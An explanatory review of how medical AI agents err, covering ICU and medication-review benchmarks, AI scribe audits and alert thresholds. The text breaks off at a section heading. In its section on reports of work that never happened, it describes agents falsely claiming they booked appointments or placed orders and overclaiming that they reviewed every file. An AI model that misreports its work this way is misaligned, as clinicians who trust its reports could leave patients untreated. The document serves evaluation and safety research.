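An early interpretation does most harm when a patient's condition changes quickly, as it does in intensive care. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on one intensive-care stay from each of 94 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records. They divided each stay into 30-minute windows. At each window tested, the agent saw only what had happened up to that point and had to say whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, list the acute problems, and recommend actions for the next hour. For the fourth task, software compared the agent's top five recommendations with red flags written by doctors, which are actions that could harm that patient at that time.

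Five senior intensive-care doctors labelled the windows, with at least two working independently on each, and the researchers kept the 930 windows on which they agreed. The doctors could see the patient's whole stay, including what happened after the window. Many earlier benchmarks instead treat whatever the original team did as correct. The reviewing doctors rated 5.2% of 2,196 recorded actions as potentially harmful, and 10% of the windows contained at least one such action. An agent scored against the original record would be marked correct for repeating these potentially harmful actions.

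The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. They gave each model four versions of the patient's history: everything recorded so far, only the current window, five windows picked out by a search program, and the contents of ICU-Evo, a memory system they built. ICU-Evo keeps recent readings, trends in vital signs and laboratory results, a log of critical events, a running summary of the stay, and "insights", which are hypotheses about how this patient differs from most. A language model updates the event log, the summary and the hypotheses every six hours.

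To measure safety, Shen and colleagues defined a harmful recommendation rate. They calculate it for each stay and then average over the stays:

harmful recommendation rate = average over stays of (recommendations that match a red flag / all recommendations).

If 5 of 50 recommendations were harmful in one stay and 30 of 100 in another, the rate would be 20%, the average of 10% and 30%. The table's problem and action columns give the share of windows in which at least one of the agent's top five answers matched the doctors' labels.

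| Model | History supplied | Status correct | Problem matched | Action matched | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Everything so far | 29.8% | 48.6% | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| | Current window | 31.5% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| | Search | 40.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% | 21.6% |
| | ICU-Evo | 45.9% | 82.3% | 67.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything so far | 29.4% | 51.0% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
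| | Current window | 23.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 16.5% |
| | Search | 28.8% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| | ICU-Evo | 31.2% | 86.7% | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Everything so far | 22.5% | 38.4% | 32.9% | 11.7% |
| | Current window | 15.2% | 21.3% | 35.2% | 8.0% |
| | Search | 31.5% | 37.9% | 45.3% | 9.5% |
| | ICU-Evo | 25.3% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The best patient-status accuracy was 0.459, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with ICU-Evo. ICU-Evo also found many more of the problems and useful actions than the other methods, but its recommendations were more often harmful. With GPT-5.4, switching from search to ICU-Evo raised the share of windows with a matching action from 48.0% to 67.6% and the harmful recommendation rate from 23.4% to 47.3%. Shen and colleagues attribute the harmful recommendations to the agent recognizing part of a syndrome and recommending the full standard treatment before ruling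 out reasons not to give it. Most of these recommendations concerned blood pressure drugs, fluids, blood thinners, and ventilation or sedation.

The 47.3% is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same study. In the five largest disease groups, which cover 77 of the 94 stays, the same setup's rate was between 10.4% and 18.2%. Even if every recommendation in the other 17 stays had been harmful, the overall average would be only about 30%. On a larger set of 11,862 windows from the same patients, labeled by a language model, the rate was 9.0%. Perhaps the 47.3% counts windows with at least one harmful recommendation, which would give a much higher number, but that is a guess.

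The trade-off is also less clear in these other figures. With GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo had a higher rate of harmful recommendations than search in three of the five disease groups and a lower rate in the other two. On the larger set, its rate was slightly lower (9.0% against 9.6%). So an agent that recommends more should have its extra recommendations checked for safety, but RealICU does not reliably predict how many of them will be harmful.

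### How much of the gap is hindsight

Shen and colleagues argue that the agents know enough medicine and struggle mainly with combining evidence over time. Their evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed almost perfectly with the doctors about patient status when it could see the whole stay, scoring 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.365 when it worked forward in time as an agent with ICU-Evo.

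But the model that scored 0.987 also had access to later data. Suppose a patient's blood pressure dips slightly at noon, and a scan at four o'clock reveals internal bleeding. A doctor who has seen the scan will probably label noon as "deteriorating". At noon, though, the dip had several harmless explanations, and neither an agent nor a doctor could have been sure. So some of the gap comes from uncertainty that better reasoning couldn't remove. The same applies to red flags, since a recommendation may count as harmful because of something discovered later. Measuring how much of the gap this explains would require doctors to assess the same windows without seeing what came next, which the study didn't include.

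But hindsight can't explain everything. The doctors labelled 63.0% of the windows "stable", so a program that always answered "stable" would be right that often. The best agent was right 45.9% of the time, so it failed to recognize a stable patient in at least 17% of the windows. A monitoring agent that makes this mistake could raise many needless alerts.

Plain accuracy overrates a program that always gives the same answer. The 0.365 is a macro-F1 score, which gives each of the three answers equal weight. The constant program would score about 0.26 on that measure. Only four of the twelve setups did better, and two of those only slightly. Most of the agents were therefore little or no better than a fixed answer, even on the measure that favours them.

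### Whether a saved interpretation misleads the agent

Shen and colleagues' second explanation is anchoring, which means relying too heavily on an early judgement and failing to revise it. One of their cases shows how this could happen. A 55-year-old woman had severe bleeding around the brain, and for days the pressure inside her skull kept rising sharply. ICU-Evo saved a hypothesis that she would need "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment with concentrated salt solutions or similar drugs, which draw water out of the brain. By day eight, her blood sodium had reached 155 mmol/L, well above normal, and the doctors warned in their labels against further routine use of these drugs, but the agent still recommended them. Its memory of recent trends contained no sodium values, so nothing there counted against the saved hypothesis.

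A second case, the researchers' example of anchoring, is weaker. The patient had a heart defect that kept oxygen saturation permanently low, at 85% to 93%. The doctors' red flag, or prohibited action, was raising it above 95%. The agent recommended a target of 88% to 92% and warned against giving too much oxygen, yet the scoring software counted this as a match for the red flag. The advice was still wrong, because the doctors had also written that the patient should receive oxygen only below 85% or with symptoms, but it was far milder than the prohibited action. The software judges matches by how similar two phrases are in meaning, so it may count a warning against an action as a match for that action.

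The main statistical evidence for anchoring comes from rerunning the test without ICU-Evo's saved hypotheses. If the hypotheses mislead the agent, it should do better without them. The share of windows with a matching action rose from 52.6% to 60.1% for Qwen3-235B but fell from 67.6% to 55.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not report this test for GPT-5.4.

Even the Qwen result is weak evidence about hypotheses in particular, because removing the log of critical events, which contains facts rather than interpretations, raised the share to 59.5%, almost as much as removing the hypotheses did. Removing the trends or the running summary also helped, so Qwen may simply have performed better with less text. Its rate of harmful recommendations also rose without the hypotheses, from 11.7% to 14.1%. Each setup ran only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

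Other studies support the general idea better. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that their judgements of urgency did not improve with information beyond the patient's opening complaint. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models usually started with the right type of disease but did not make the diagnosis more precise when later results warranted it.

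An agent may also settle on an answer too early because it rarely declines to answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models multiple-choice medical questions with the correct option removed. On 500 questions from one set, the models picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested on record audits also committed to answers too readily, and the most accurate was right in 76.1% of cases.

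A monitoring agent that saves its conclusions between runs faces this risk every day. Saving the evidence with each conclusion may not be enough, because ICU-Evo already saved the facts for and against each hypothesis.

### Standard advice for a patient it doesn't fit

The clearest evidence on the second pattern comes from medication reviews, in which a clinician checks whether a patient's drugs are still safe and suitable. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on this task. The model read each patient's record once and could not look anything up, so it was not an agent, but a monitoring agent has to make the same kind of judgement after it fetches a medication list.

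Normand and colleagues picked 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. One hundred met a known criterion for risky prescribing, and another hundred did not but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred, half of whom the model had flagged, came from the remaining patients who met no criterion. After the researchers removed 23 cases with poor data, one experienced clinician reviewed the model's answers for the other 277.

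In the headline result, the model flagged all 206 patients who the clinician found had a problem requiring action. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71, so it was right about whether a problem existed in 95.7% of patients. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and it proposed the right action for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, its output was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%). Among patients who needed action, it was fully correct for just over a third (71 of 206).

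The 95.7% agreement rate between the model and the clinician is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case and may have anchored on it. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient and found that its flags varied. They estimated that a new run would have matched the clinician's verdicts in about 88% of patients. They attribute the difference of about 8 points to anchoring and consider it a minimum estimate.

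They then sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information is uncertain | 51 | Pausing methotrexate, a drug that a specialist manages, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a standard rule without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail woman of 80 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the patient needs both to make up a dose of 3.75 mg |
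| Factual error | 25 | Stating that a brand of angina drug contains clopidogrel, which it does not |
| Right goal, unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

When recommending treatment for an 80-year-old woman, the model gave nearly all the weight to her diagnoses and little to her frailty, though both were in her record. She had coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease, and her recorded risk of death was 69%. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The model recommended restarting all four drugs, which guidelines would favour for a fitter patient with the same diagnoses. The clinician judged that stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning.

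Normand and colleagues conclude that context was the main problem, since only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors. That share depends on how one classifies the failures. In nine of the overconfidence failures, the model did not notice a safety concern, such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid, and these could equally be gaps in drug knowledge. The researchers also describe the 30 failures about practice as a gap in knowledge of British prescribing habits. Counting both groups as knowledge errors raises the share to 64 of 178 (36%), which is still a minority.

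It is less certain that the model reasoned badly about context, because some of the context was missing. The records contained coded entries without full clinical notes, so they rarely showed what a patient wanted from treatment. The model's instructions also pushed it to act. They ruled out vague recommendations and referrals that didn't state what needed to happen, which may help explain why it paused the methotrexate instead of suggesting a call to the specialist.

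In other cases, though, the model had both the facts and a warning, so misweighting explains its failures better than missing information does. Its instructions included a note that two prescriptions for the same drug are often a deliberate way to reach a dose, but it still treated the ramipril tablets as a mistake. It also recommended the four heart drugs despite an instruction to consider whether the patient was near the end of life.

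The researchers also compared several models, using another language model to score the answers from 0 to 1. The original gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting, 0.435 at high and 0.426 at low, so longer reasoning did not help much. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196, and MedGemma 27B, a version trained for medicine, scored 0.239. Medical training helped a little, but gpt-oss-120b, a larger general model, did far better. None of these models was among the strongest even when the study appeared.

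A clinician estimated that if someone had followed the bad advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. In one case, the advice was to abruptly stop a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, which could have caused severe harm. Medication reviews concern long-term treatment, however, and the same kind of error in an urgent alert could be more dangerous.

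### One result against a documented diagnosis

The third pattern appears in a complete log from *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 100 tasks. The tasks come from real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. They span 21 specialties and require an average of 27 tool calls. They use real patient records, de-identified and altered to protect privacy, and a panel of 11 doctors checked the tasks.

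An agent has 14 tools for searching the record, placing orders and writing documents. The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total, each testing one step, such as finding a result or ordering the right drug. Software checks orders directly in the record system, and a language model grades most of the reasoning and written notes against a rubric. The agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, so an otherwise good answer can fail because of one missing detail.

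Each of twelve models attempted every task three times:

| Model | Tasks passed, average per run | Tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 2% |
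| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% |

These results cover twelve models from the first half of 2026, the same twelve that Liu and colleagues' public leaderboard listed in June. Later benchmarks have reused the tasks. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) combines them with two other sets to study how the software around a model affects its work, and *InclusionMed* (2026) includes them in a broader collection of health tests.

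On average, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8% tested carrying out an action, 18.4% tested documentation and 12.4% tested data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But they sorted the failures by what each checkpoint tests, not by what went wrong, so the shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. One error can also make an agent fail several checkpoints, as happens in the published log.

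In that task, Claude Opus 4.6 plays an endocrinologist. The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, so her adrenal glands produce too little of the hormone cortisol. She reports tiredness, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and a poor appetite, and the agent has to decide whether her treatment is adequate.

Whether a patient with adrenal insufficiency needs fludrocortisone depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also make too little aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body hold on to salt. Patients then need fludrocortisone to replace it. In secondary adrenal insufficiency, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone, so fludrocortisone is unnecessary and can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload.

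The run went as follows:

1. The agent fetched the patient's diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. The diagnosis code was for adrenal insufficiency of an unspecified type. She was taking 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day, a replacement for cortisol, and using steroid eye drops. Her renin, a substance that often rises when the body lacks aldosterone, was high at 16.0 ng/mL/h.
2. It looked for codes that would reveal the cause and found none.
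3. It searched the clinical notes and found a phone call from 18 days earlier. The note described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency", diagnosed in 2019, and attributed it to long-term steroid eye drops and opioid use. The agent called this note "very informative".
4. It then searched for the code for primary adrenal insufficiency, which was not in the record.
5. After 44 tool calls, it wrote a plan stating that her condition was "most consistent with PRIMARY adrenal insufficiency". It cited the high renin, sodium and potassium values near the edges of their normal ranges, and her underactive thyroid, which can occur alongside the primary form.
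6. It recommended raising the hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day and starting fludrocortisone.

The agent had read the correct diagnosis and its cause but gave both less weight than the renin result. Other facts it had fetched also counted against its conclusion. The patient's aldosterone was 37.0 ng/dL, which is not low, and one would expect a low level if her adrenal glands were damaged. She was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin by itself. Her blood pressure had reached 164/86, and fludrocortisone could push it higher.

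A documented diagnosis can be wrong, and a good doctor might well question this one after seeing the renin result. The agent listed tests that would help settle the question, including one for adrenal antibodies. But it recommended starting the drug without waiting for the results, and in its plan it presented the new diagnosis as a finding rather than a disagreement with the notes.

The agent passed two of the six checkpoints. It failed a reasoning checkpoint because its diagnosis was wrong, and the error carried over into the documentation. It also failed data retrieval, because it found the diagnosis code but left the code out of its answer, and it never placed the required referral to a cardiologist.

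This kind of error was uncommon. Liu and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that both rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 reported specific values from the record more faithfully and made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better.

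A program that checks statements against the record would miss most cases where evidence gets the wrong weight, but it might have caught the adrenal error, because the plan contradicts a sentence in the notes.

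## Invented findings, omitted findings and false reports of finished work

An agent that has found the right evidence and weighed it sensibly can still report it wrongly. Imagine that it sends the nurse this message about Mrs. Alder:

> Weight 71.0 kg, up 1.0 kg from 70.0 kg at discharge. Patient reports no leg swelling. Potassium and kidney tests ordered for today.

The discharge weight is an *altered value*, because the hospital recorded 150 lb, which is 68.0 kg. The remark about swelling is an *invented fact*, because nobody has asked her about it. The agent also read that the hospital had halved her furosemide but left this out of the message, which makes it an *omitted fact*. The laboratory system rejected the order, so the last sentence is a *false completion*, a claim that the agent finished something it didn't.

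The nurse reads that Mrs. Alder has gained a little weight, has no swelling and has tests on the way, and reasonably leaves the case until tomorrow. A doctor who opens the message later will assume that she still takes 40 mg twice a day, and may add a second drug when restoring the old dose would be enough. The message can also mislead the agent if the agent saves it for its next run. If Mrs. Alder weighs 71.5 kg the next morning, the agent will calculate a gain of 1.5 kg instead of 3.5 kg. It will also wait for test results that will never arrive. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review of 113 publications, treats this spread of errors through later steps as a particular danger of agents, which may take dozens of actions before a person checks them.

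The altered weight and the invented remark are both hallucinations, although some audits count altered values separately.

### Why omissions are harder to check

The nurse can check the discharge weight in seconds by opening the discharge summary, and the order by looking at the laboratory's list. The remark about swelling takes longer to check because it has no source she can open, so she must search the notes and call logs to be sure it isn't there. She knows to check these three items because the message mentions them, but it omits the dose change. To notice that, she would have to read the discharge summary herself, or know that hospitals often change furosemide doses and wonder why the message doesn't mention the dose.

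Software has the same difficulty. A program can compare every number in a message with the record, but to find omissions it needs a list of what the message should contain. A rule that every message about heart failure must state recent dose changes would catch this omission, but not one that nobody had thought of.

This also makes omission rates less certain than hallucination rates. A rater who sees only the agent's output will undercount omissions, while one with a long checklist may count things that a good doctor would leave out.

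### Rates in treatment advice and health summaries

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in advice about stroke patients. It tested six open-weight models, first alone and then inside a framework that added three components. One summarized the case, one led the model through four diagnostic steps, and one limited the answer to four options, including clot-dissolving drugs and mechanical removal of the clot.

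On average across the six models, 33.6% of cases contained a hallucination without the framework and 20.6% with it. The share of cases with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The best setup, DeepSeek-R1 with the framework, hallucinated in 10.9% of cases and omitted something in 14.7%.

These figures are yes-or-no counts, so a case with five invented facts weighs the same as a case with one. The main article does not state who marked the errors, which matters most for the omissions. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the case summaries for every model, so the weaker models had help from a stronger one. That help may have made little difference, because the summaries added only 0.6 percentage points to the accuracy of treatment recommendations.

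Yan and colleagues suggest that the best setup's error rates may be acceptable if a physician makes the final decision. A monitoring agent using the same model would probably do worse, because the researchers gave the model each stroke case as a single paragraph and excluded cases with incomplete information.

*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported safety gaps in 17% of the summaries by Google's personal health agent, but most of these involved only mild potential harm. The figure comes from *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026). One component of the agent wrote health summaries for 30 people from their questionnaires, blood tests and wearable devices, and five clinicians evaluated them. The safety review found no or minimal potential harm in 83%, mild harm in 15%, and moderate to severe harm in 2%.

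The 17% covers potential harm from any cause, most of it mild, so it is not a hallucination rate. The percentages probably refer to the clinicians' individual ratings rather than to the 30 summaries, since 2% of 30 is less than one summary. If all five clinicians rated every summary, 2% would be three of 150 ratings. The agent ran on Gemini 2.0, an old model by the time the study appeared, and its medical records contained only blood tests.

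Most of the severe errors in a much larger test were omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed it was severe.

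If followed, advice from 20 language models and four clinical search tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which here means that the advice left out an action, such as a test, not that a report left out a fact.

A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed with physicians' scores about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Wu and colleagues found it very strict. It often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The true share of omissions may therefore be lower, though omissions would probably still be the most common kind of error.

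### Audits of AI-written notes

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the note. They don't monitor patients, but they have to report clinical facts faithfully, and doctors have checked their work in ordinary practice. Such checks are fairly rare. According to *From authoring to editing*, most error rates for scribes come from validation studies instead.

In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe incorrectly recorded something that was said, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

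Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more likely to be dangerous. The physicians gave 9 of the 41 hallucinations one of the top two severity ratings, against 7 of the 64 omissions. In all, 19 notes (5.3%) had an error that serious. Examples included an instruction to start aspirin that was never part of the plan, a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and the omission of a scan the doctor had discussed.

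The physicians volunteered and rated notes from their own visits, usually within a few hours. This makes the ratings subjective, but the physicians had been at the visits, so they could notice some of what the notes left out. Mrs. Alder's agent reads her record without a witness who could notice what it omits.

Scribe errors can also reach a monitoring agent. Physicians did not edit the scribe's draft in 14.9% of 960 notes with editing data. If one of those notes wrongly listed diabetes, an agent could repeat the error, and checking the agent's report against the record would not reveal it.

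Auditor General of Ontario (2026) describes a test of 20 approved AI scribes that each processed the same two simulated visits. Medical professionals found invented content in notes from nine scribes and the wrong drug in notes from twelve. Seventeen scribes (85%) left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit, and six did so in both. If those six are among the seventeen, 23 of the 40 notes (about 58%) lacked such details.

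Some physicians objected to the audit. Henry Li, an emergency physician whom JMIR interviewed, pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. Others said the tests did not account for the doctor's duty to review each note.

People also leave things out of notes, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have had mixed results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians, especially in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, however, AI notes did not consistently score below physicians' notes.

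### Why the rates can't be pooled

These figures can't be averaged into a general error rate for medical AI, because the studies counted different things. Asgari and colleagues counted by sentence, the smallest unit used. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect care.

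| Study | What the percentage counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with an error | Clinicians |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with at least one error | The doctor who saw the patient |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Scribes that made the error in testing | Medical professionals |
| Yan and colleagues | Cases with at least one error | Not stated in the main article |
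| Heydari and colleagues | Potential harm from a summary | Five clinicians |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases with a potentially severe error | A language model, using doctors' ratings |

A rate of 1.47% looks far better than the 11.5% that Taylor and colleagues found, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one is

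1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of sentences. That gives about 14% for a note of ten sentences and 36% for one of thirty. In practice errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower these shares. Still, the same scribe could truthfully advertise a rate of 1.5% or one several times higher.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination. According to *Beyond human ears*, some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include clinical inconsistencies and even omissions. The tasks differ too, because a scribe works from a conversation that contains nearly everything the note needs, while a monitoring agent chooses what to fetch from years of records. None of these percentages can be used as the expected error rate for Mrs. Alder's agent.

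A comparison within one study is more useful because the cases, definitions and raters stay the same. The stroke study is decent evidence that its framework reduced both types of error for those models, although a clinic can infer little about its own patients from the 20.6% figure.

### Reports of work that never happened

The best medical evidence on false reports of finished work is *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tested agents that help patients with requests such as appointments and refills. The leading models never reported finishing a task without making a tool call for it. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, often reported that it had booked appointments or submitted refills when no tool had run.

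More often, the agent did the task with the wrong details. Sometimes the scheduling tool returned the nearest available slot instead of the requested time, and the agent confirmed it without checking. Mrs. Alder's agent might request a visit for this afternoon, receive one for Friday, and tell the nurse "visit booked". The statement is true, but the nurse will think someone is seeing the patient today.

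Tests outside medicine found false reports of completion in a wider range of models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the software they were operating. Rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Language models that reviewed the logs often accepted the false claims. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents declared success after very little exploration. This is a concern for medical monitoring, where most readings look routine.

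An agent may also not know whether an order went through, for example after a timeout. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, classes it as a false report if the agent then describes the action as complete. The agent should instead say that it could not confirm the order.

Agents also overstate what they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. If a monitoring agent skipped a discharge summary and then reported "All outside records reviewed, no recent changes", it would discourage the nurse from opening the summary.

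User complaints show that the problem also occurs in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user reports, 10.3% of the reported failures, that described an agent misrepresenting what it had done. The number of successful runs is unknown, so these reports don't show how often the problem occurs.

A partial remedy is to have ordinary software write the status line instead of the agent. The software would print "ordered" only after the laboratory system returns an order number, and would copy the date and time from the booking. This would stop the agent from reporting a failed order as placed, but the agent could still order the wrong test.

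### Citations and retrieval

Requiring the agent to cite an entry in the record for every statement would help catch invented and altered facts. A nurse who followed the link beside "70.0 kg" would find the hospital's 150 lb, and software could block the remark about swelling because it has no source.

The evidence so far mostly concerns citations to medical sources, not to a patient's record. In Heydari and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the citations credible in 77.6% of the agent's summaries, against 42.7% of the base model's. That leaves more than a fifth of the agent's summaries without citations rated credible, and even a credible source may not support the sentence that cites it. The review of agentic health AI found that invented citations looked more plausible to clinicians than other kinds of hallucination. Wu and colleagues did not score citations, although users of clinical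 AI tools value them.

Accurate citations don't prevent every error. The agent could cite a real entry in the medication list, "furosemide 40 mg twice a day", that is out of date. It could also cite every sentence in its message correctly and still omit the change of dose.

Retrieval, in which the system looks up guidelines or articles before it answers, addresses false statements about medicine. The four clinical tools that Wu and colleagues tested all use retrieval, and they had the lowest rates of severe error. But these tools also come with carefully written instructions, so retrieval may be only part of the reason. Heydari and colleagues' summary-writing component, which could search the web and medical databases, correctly answered 83.6% of more than 2,000 exam questions. The same model scored 81.8% without the tools and the step-by-step procedure around them. Heydari and colleagues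 warn that the open web can return conflicting or poor evidence, and they recommend limiting searches to trusted sources.

Checking the agent's claims against a guideline can catch errors about furosemide in general, but not errors about Mrs. Alder. Forty milligrams twice a day would pass the check because it is a normal dose, even though it is wrong for her this week.

### Declining to answer

An agent can abstain from giving a verdict when the evidence is too thin, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Heydari and colleagues tested this in the component that plans data analyses. One item in their scoring was whether a plan checked if there was enough data to answer the question. A language model, whose scores agreed well with those of human experts, gave the base model 5.3% on this item and the component 66.5%. Better design can therefore help a great deal, although the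 component still fell about a third short of full marks.

An agent that notices a gap may still answer instead of declining, since the models that Handler and colleagues tested often picked an answer when none was right.

Abstaining can also do harm. Wu and colleagues found that a doctor receiving no advice and doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what an answer leaves out, from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1.

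A monitoring agent that can't open Mrs. Alder's discharge summary should therefore pass the case to the nurse and state which document is missing and why it matters, rather than abstain by ending its run. Heydari and colleagues propose a similar hand-off to a clinician for high-risk questions, but they have yet to test it for false reassurance and needless escalation. Older patients' records nearly always lack something, so an agent that handed over every incomplete record might hand over most of its patients.

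## The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms

An agent that passes more cases to a nurse misses fewer emergencies, but the nurse then has less time for each case. The agent's threshold is the point at which it alerts someone. Suppose a clinic relied only on Mrs. Alder's weight gain over two days. A threshold of 1 kg would catch the fluid early, but a heavy dressing gown might also trigger an alert. A threshold of 4 kg would cause few needless alerts, but it would miss her three-kilogram gain. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the clinic needs better information, such as the fact that her furosemide dose was halved.

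The wording of a language model's instructions partly sets its threshold. Kim and colleagues raised Sentinel's threshold by telling it not to escalate a case merely because the patient had many illnesses or no recent contact with a clinician. They also told it to choose "emergency" if an immediate danger was uncertain but possible, which lowers the threshold. A clinic can then decide which urgency levels reach a nurse. Of 500 readings, Sentinel labelled 63 as emergencies, 103 as urgent and 101 as "monitor". The nurse would get 63 alerts if the clinic forwarded only emergencies, 166 if it included urgent cases, and 267 if it also included "monitor" cases.

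### What the right setting depends on

Let *p* be the chance that a patient needs action, *M* the harm if nobody acts, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, including the nurse's time and any needless treatment. Let *r* be the chance that an alert brings help soon enough to prevent the harm. An alert is worth sending when

*p* × *r* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *r* × *M*).

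If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm and help always arrives in time, the agent should alert someone whenever the probability of an emergency, *p*, is above 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%, if help arrives in time in only half of cases, and no alert is worth sending if help never arrives in time.

How quickly a patient needs a response depends on how fast the illness progresses. Fluid usually builds up over days, so a nurse who calls Mrs. Alder tomorrow may still prevent a hospital stay. The same delay could be fatal for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

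Staff capacity matters because *r* depends on the number of alerts. If a nurse can handle 30 alerts a day and the agent sends 60, half of them wait, and some of those may be emergencies. Staff who see mostly false alarms also start dismissing alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode 37.9% to 59.6% of alerts from monitoring and decision-support software, though some of those overrides were surely right. A lower threshold can therefore lead to more missed emergencies if it overloads staff.

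### Three trials of heart failure monitoring

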